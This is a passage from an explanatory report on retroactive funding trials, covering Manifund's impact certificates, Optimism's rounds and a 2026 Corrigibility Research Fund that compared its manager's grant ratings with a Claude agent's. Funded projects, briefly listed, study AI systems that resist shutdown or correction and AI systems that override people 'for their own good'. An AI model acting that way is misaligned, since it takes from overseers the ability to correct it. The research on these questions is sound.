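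The profitable project was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the course at $7,500. One investor had bought all the shares for $300, so the whole payment went to the investor and none to the teacher. Alexander also tried to value the course by guessing how many students would later donate or take useful jobs, and got about $100,000, a figure he didn't trust. By the time the judges valued the course, they knew how many students had come, but they still had to guess what it was worth.

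Six months was also too short for the most ambitious project, a certificate market for Indian journalism. One judge recommended $50,000 for it, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects together, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges were assessing an unfinished project on its prospects, as grantmakers do. He offered its owners a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 if it later succeeded.

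The promise of payment seems to have had little effect on which good projects went ahead. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into subsidies for real-money prediction markets, which the judges hadn't particularly wanted. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a site that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder had priced it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Another of the top five projects was part of a doctoral dissertation, and much of that work would presumably have happened anyway.

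Manifund could have learned more by asking every founder who didn't get an investor whether they did the project anyway. If most of them did, the market was mainly moving money between people. Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. Manifund gave it seven, mostly because the process had worked from start to finish.

### Essays and monthly payments

Two of the other markets were for essays. Manifund invited entrants in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI worldviews to sell shares in their possible winnings. Five essays got certificates, and none won. A $6,000 contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors. Certificates suit essays poorly because writers need little money to start, and an investor who buys in after an essay is finished can't affect whether it gets written.

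Manifund also organised a market for projects that would help users of Manifold, the prediction market site it grew out of. It tested three changes in this market (Manifund, 2024).

- Judges made offers every month instead of once at the end. They valued only the work done so far, while founders expected to do more, so nobody accepted an offer until the last round. The judges also found the work tedious, and the final valuations were a month late.
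- An automated trader stood ready to buy or sell shares at any time. Nobody could bet against a project without already owning shares in it, and prices ended up too high.
- Founders set their own share price without an auction. This was simpler, but a founder who asked for too much got nothing, and people found it more confusing than the auction.

The market paid $16,000 to 12 projects, and the best of them had raised no money from investors. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. This is fairly damaging to the case for certificates, because all they add to a prize is upfront money from investors.

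### A market with five possible buyers

The largest trial was part of ACX Grants 2024, Alexander's programme for charitable and scientific projects. He turned down 317 of 351 proposals and invited the rejected applicants to sell impact certificates instead. About 140 were interested and qualified, but only 44 had finished the paperwork when the market opened. This time anyone could invest. To stay within securities law, Manifund paid any returns in credit that investors could only donate to other charities.

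Five funders were supposed to consider buying certificates later: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the next round of ACX Grants. They were to treat a finished project like a new proposal that was certain to succeed. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of investors funding a $50,000 campaign for an animal welfare law in Norway. If the law passes, a charity that would have paid up to $75,000 to get it passed pays the investors $75,000.

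At those prices, investors break even only if the campaign has a two-thirds chance of success, and they need better odds to earn any return for waiting. But the projects on the market were ones Alexander had just rejected, often because he doubted they would work. Investors therefore had to be much more confident than Alexander, who was one of the main buyers, and then hope he would admit his mistake. He also said he wouldn't buy any certificate that he valued at less than half its starting price, so a partial success could pay nothing.

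Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. Even this overstates the demand, because halfway through the trial, Manifund recruited 24 people and gave each of them $500 of a donor's money to invest. One especially thoughtful participant received an extra $5,000. Together they invested about $17,000, apparently a third of the total. They wrote useful comments and mostly enjoyed it. But most projects needed far more than $500, and one participant, in *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, planned to split his money into five stakes of $100. Some participants disliked being asked to seek a profit from charity.

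The buyers' promise was also weaker than it appeared. Manifund's retrospective says that five funders had agreed to take part, while Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) says that four had "expressed interest". When it was time to judge the projects, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* called the promised standard "meaningless/underspecified", because finished projects have a track record that new proposals lack. Alexander considered asking his experts what the results were worth, or finding a way to disguise the finished projects as new proposals.

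It is unclear whether any of the five funders ever bought a certificate. Manifold Markets' prediction market on the question, *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, was still open in September 2025. Nineteen of the 20 certificates listed stood at exactly 50%, which suggests that hardly anyone had bet. The open market is weak evidence, since someone may have forgotten to close it. But investors in the next certificate market would want to know what happened in the last one, and they can't easily find out.

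This trial could have produced good evidence about whether certificates cause new work. All the applicants had been refused a grant, so most of them presumably needed money. Manifund could compare what the 12 projects that reached their minimum funding had done after a year with what the others had done. If the funded projects went ahead and the others didn't, the investors' money caused the new work. That still wouldn't show that the promised payment mattered, because the investors might have donated the same money without it. To test this, Manifund would have to offer certificates for some randomly chosen projects and ask for ordinary donations to the rest.

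### Manifund's conclusions

By May 2024 Manifund was less enthusiastic about certificates. It had struggled to interest investors and hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Finding someone to pay for finished work was even harder, because most donors want their money to make something new happen.

Two years later, Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* recounts that nobody signed up for a session on the subject that one of its founders offered at a conference attended by Alexander and Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent certificates. The essay says the plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out", because good investors are scarce and small markets aren't worth the complication.

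The 12 projects of 2024 raised about $4,200 each. If an investor bought one outright and earned 15% in a year, the profit would be about $630. At $150 an hour, that pays for roughly four hours of work, which is too little time to vet a project, help its founder and find a buyer. The same 15% return on a $1 million project would pay for 1,000 hours. Certificates might therefore work better for large projects, but a funder would have to promise millions of dollars to test this.

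Manifund still thinks impact markets are the best way known to coordinate charity on a large scale, but for now it suggests that founders start ordinary companies instead of nonprofits. Under the plan described in a reply below *What happened to impact markets*, small funders would buy shares in the company, and large funders would later award it a prize or invest at a higher price. This replaces an unfamiliar contract with one that lawyers already understand. But it doesn't address the shortage of buyers, and a company that produces a proof about off-switches would still have nothing to sell.

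A reader also objected that most of the work certificates pay for would have happened anyway, and that people won't respond to a reward they aren't sure of getting. The reader suggested giving extra money to the best-performing grantees. Manifund replied that Coefficient Giving was already doing something similar with its very large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, although early donors get nothing back.

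### Optimism's retroactive rounds

Optimism, which proposed a "Results Oracle" with Vitalik Buterin, has run the largest trial of retroactive funding. It developed a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, and rewards free software and other work that the blockchain's users rely on. The first round, in late 2021, paid $1 million to 58 projects. The third, which ended in January 2024, paid 501 projects a total of 30 million OP, Optimism's own digital currency, then worth about $100 million.

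In the first round, about two dozen selected people used quadratic voting, where the number of points needed to vote for a project is the square of the number of votes. A voter with 100 points could give ten votes to one project (10² = 100) or five votes to each of four projects (4 × 5² = 100). Voters can show strong support for a project, but doing so leaves them far fewer points for others. By the third round, about 145 voters proposed a sum for each project they chose to assess. A project needed at least 17 votes to be paid, and the amount depended on the median proposal.

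Using the median stops a few friends of a project from pushing up its payment. But it also means that a lone judge who sees something the others have missed has little effect on the payment, as may have happened with the journalism market in Alexander's trial.

More than 600 projects applied to the third round, so a voter who spent ten minutes on each would have needed over 100 hours. Voters complained that they couldn't compare a programming tool with a podcast, and that applicants described their own impact in whatever terms suited them. Well-known projects had an advantage because they could reach 17 votes more easily.

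In 2024 Optimism switched to narrower rounds. In its fourth round, which covered applications that run on its network of blockchains, voters stopped judging projects one by one and instead decided how much weight to give measurements such as transactions, fees and users who had passed checks against fake accounts. A formula then calculated each project's payment. In 2025 Optimism began paying some projects monthly, using algorithms to measure their contribution.

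These changes made judging cheaper and easier to predict, but they also made the programme more vulnerable to the Goodhart effect. A developer who knows that transactions count towards a reward can design an application to produce a lot of them. Safety funders couldn't copy the formula, because nobody records the accidents that an alignment method prevented, whereas a blockchain records every transaction publicly. Optimism also benefits when more people use its software, so it has a commercial reason to keep paying.

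The first round came only months after the proposal, so it mostly rewarded work that was already under way. Later rounds could have influenced what people chose to build, because developers had seen Optimism pay. Developers also had reason to be cautious, because the OP currency lost most of its value in the two years after the third round.

Researchers could use public code archives to measure the effect. Whenever Optimism changes which kinds of software qualify, they could count the new projects of each kind started before and after the announcement, and compare the counts with those for a rival blockchain that offers no such rewards. A rise in projects that start after the announcement and survive for a year would be good evidence of an effect, and much stronger evidence than a rise in applications, because people can apply with work they have already done.

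### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The Corrigibility Research Fund, started in 2026, tries the idea in AI safety. It pays for research on how to build corrigible AI systems. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment research, provided the initial money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, hosts the fund and has the final say on payments.

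In practice, one unpaid volunteer makes the decisions. He works on alignment at MIRI, has his own theory of corrigibility, and had never made grants before. He can't pay himself, his family or his MIRI colleagues, however good their work is.

The fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, about half on grants and half on prizes for research done that year. The grants are meant to let people start work, and the prizes to pay them more if it turns out well. This is a sensible answer to the timing problem, because a researcher like Lena could pay her rent in the first month and still have a reason to finish.

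More than 100 people applied in the first round, which closed on 23 August. They asked for about $2.5 million in total, and the median request was $25,000. Eight applications won grants, a success rate similar to the Alignment Project's one in thirteen.

| Recipient | Grant | Project | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | $35,000 | A test of corrigible behaviour, and training models to have it | Graduate thesis on corrigibility |
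| Jared Glover | $20,000 | How models represent corrigibility internally | Robotics, then self-funded AI research |
| Florian Dietz | $20,000 | A channel for a model to report its own misbehaviour | Independent alignment research |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | $20,000 | A mathematical definition of corrigibility | Philosophy and industry; economics |
| Rubi Hudson | $20,000 | A new research group, Principled Agents | The 2025 paper on corrigibility |
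| Alfaxad Eyembe | $12,500 | Games for studying corrigibility | AI engineering |
| Ben Saudek | $3,000 | Training a corrigible model | Student essays on corrigibility |
| Nick R. | $1,500 | A pilot study of AI systems that override people for their own good | Medicine |

### Comparing the manager with Claude

The manager read every application and rated about 75% not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. He then gave 93 of the applications, one at a time, to an agent running Claude Opus 5, along with an early draft of his views on what to fund. The agent researched each applicant and gave its own rating.

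The two ratings matched in 73% of cases. The manager pointed out that a rule of rating every application not promising would have matched his ratings more often, about 75% of the time. That rule would be useless because it would never find anyone to fund. A fairer comparison is with chance. If the manager and Claude had each given the same number of each rating but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on roughly 61% of applications. They therefore disagreed about 30% less often than they would have by chance, which is close to the figure for the two NeurIPS committees in 2021.

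But the NeurIPS committees worked independently, while Claude had the manager's written views and could sometimes see his emails to the applicant. So the match partly reflects how well Claude could imitate him, rather than how well either of them could recognise good research.

The disagreements were probably more useful. In about a fifth of cases, the manager and Claude disagreed about whether the applicant was promising. After looking again, the manager adopted Claude's view in about 12 of these cases. In about four others, he added notes to his instructions, and a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, then agreed with him. He overruled Claude in the remaining three. Neither dismissed an applicant whom the other thought very promising.

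All this took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and the manager was often doing something else at the same time. The second opinion took little time, but nobody knows yet whether it improved his choices. He named nine other applicants he had strongly considered, so in a year he could compare their work with that of the eight winners. AISI could do the same with its shortlist, though his groups are even smaller.

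### Applications written by AI

The manager counted it against applicants if AI had obviously written their proposals. He could think of two fairly innocent explanations, that the applicant didn't speak fluent English or was too busy with research. He worried more that the applicant might not care much, might write worse than the AI, might be unable to see how bad the result was, or might have told an AI agent to find some money.

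One common sign was a list of impressive counts, such as the number of experiments run without a failure, when the manager wanted an idea. Claude tended to be impressed when an applicant's code passed as many tests as the application claimed. The manager cared little about this, because he was worried about people who only pretended to understand corrigibility. In two cases he couldn't talk Claude out of a favourable rating. Both applicants were established academics who had cited his work, superficially in his view, in text he thought AI had written.

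He knows that this policy may exclude talented outsiders who use AI because they don't know how to write a convincing proposal, and he says he has no solution. One solution might be to ask applicants for a short call. He talked to a few finalists he was unsure about, but only after the main cut. An applicant who hid the AI's style well would also have passed the first check, so the policy partly selects for people who edit carefully. Nick R., the physician, had marked which parts of his proposal came from conversations with AI, and this counted in his favour.

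### Why the fund avoided famous names

The manager thinks that an applicant's record is often better evidence than the application, and that a record of good alignment work makes fraud less likely. But he worries that funders who rely on records will keep paying people they already know and make the field insular. He was looking for relative outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before there was any money in it. He also prefers not to pay for research that a company like Anthropic would eagerly hire someone to do.

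This policy suits a small fund. A well-known researcher has other funders, so $20,000 from this one changes little, while the same sum might bring a robotics entrepreneur or an economist into the field. The manager values a lasting career change far more than the project itself. He accepts that some grantees may deliver nothing and that the best may eventually work for AI companies.

He did fund some experienced people. He had missed Hudson's paper when it came out but admired it when he found it, and he gave Hudson's new group $20,000, partly to encourage larger funders. He still disagrees with some of the paper and was debating it publicly with Hudson. The paper came out before the fund existed, so the fund can't have prompted it, and the grant also works a little like a recognition prize.

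### Whether the money changed anyone's work

Kahn, Hudson and Saudek were already studying corrigibility and received $58,000 of the $132,000. The grants may let them do more of it. The other five grants went to people who had mainly worked on other topics, and several of them changed their plans while applying. Glover's first proposal looked to the manager like general interpretability work, and he made it more relevant after they talked. Wang and Liu replaced a marginal proposal with a much better one. This shows that the prospect of a grant changed what people proposed within a few weeks, but not whether they will still be working on corrigibility in 2028.

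The money had less influence on which questions people chose. The announcement welcomed everything from pure theory to surveys, but many applicants wanted to test whether today's models misbehave when people correct them, a kind of project the manager finds easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work, mathematical definitions or research on how corrigibility training might affect the AI systems' own welfare. Applicants seem to have looked for projects similar to what they already knew how to do.

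The effect of the prizes is harder to see. The fund planned to award $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Researchers don't have to apply, because the manager looks for good work himself and accepts suggestions. This saves researchers time, but it also means he has no list of people who tried to win.

The prizes cover work from all of 2026, including the months before the fund existed, when nobody could have been working in the hope of winning. Research that started later might be a response to the prizes, though the expected reward was small. If 100 people had an equal chance at $100,000, each could expect $1,000 on average, or less than seven hours' pay at $150 an hour. The manager hopes public recognition will matter too. If the fund continues, which he can't promise, he also intends to reward work from earlier years. That would help researchers whose projects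 take longer than a few months.

The same person chooses the grantees and the prizewinners, so he may overrate the projects he chose to fund. He has also published a long account of his views, which helps honest researchers understand what he wants but also helps others imitate it. A second judge who hadn't seen the list of grants would make the prizes more informative.

The fund could learn whether its prizes prompted the work by asking each winner when the project began, when they first heard of the prizes, and what they would otherwise have done. It would do better to ask before announcing the winners, since people who know they have won have a reason to overstate the prize's influence. Outsiders could also count papers on corrigibility. If researchers usually publish ten in six months, 13 could easily be chance, but 25 could not. Even a large rise might be due to AI companies' growing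 interest in the subject, so the count would need to be compared with that for a similar topic that had no prize. The fund could still add these questions to the form for the second round of grants, which closes on 31 October.
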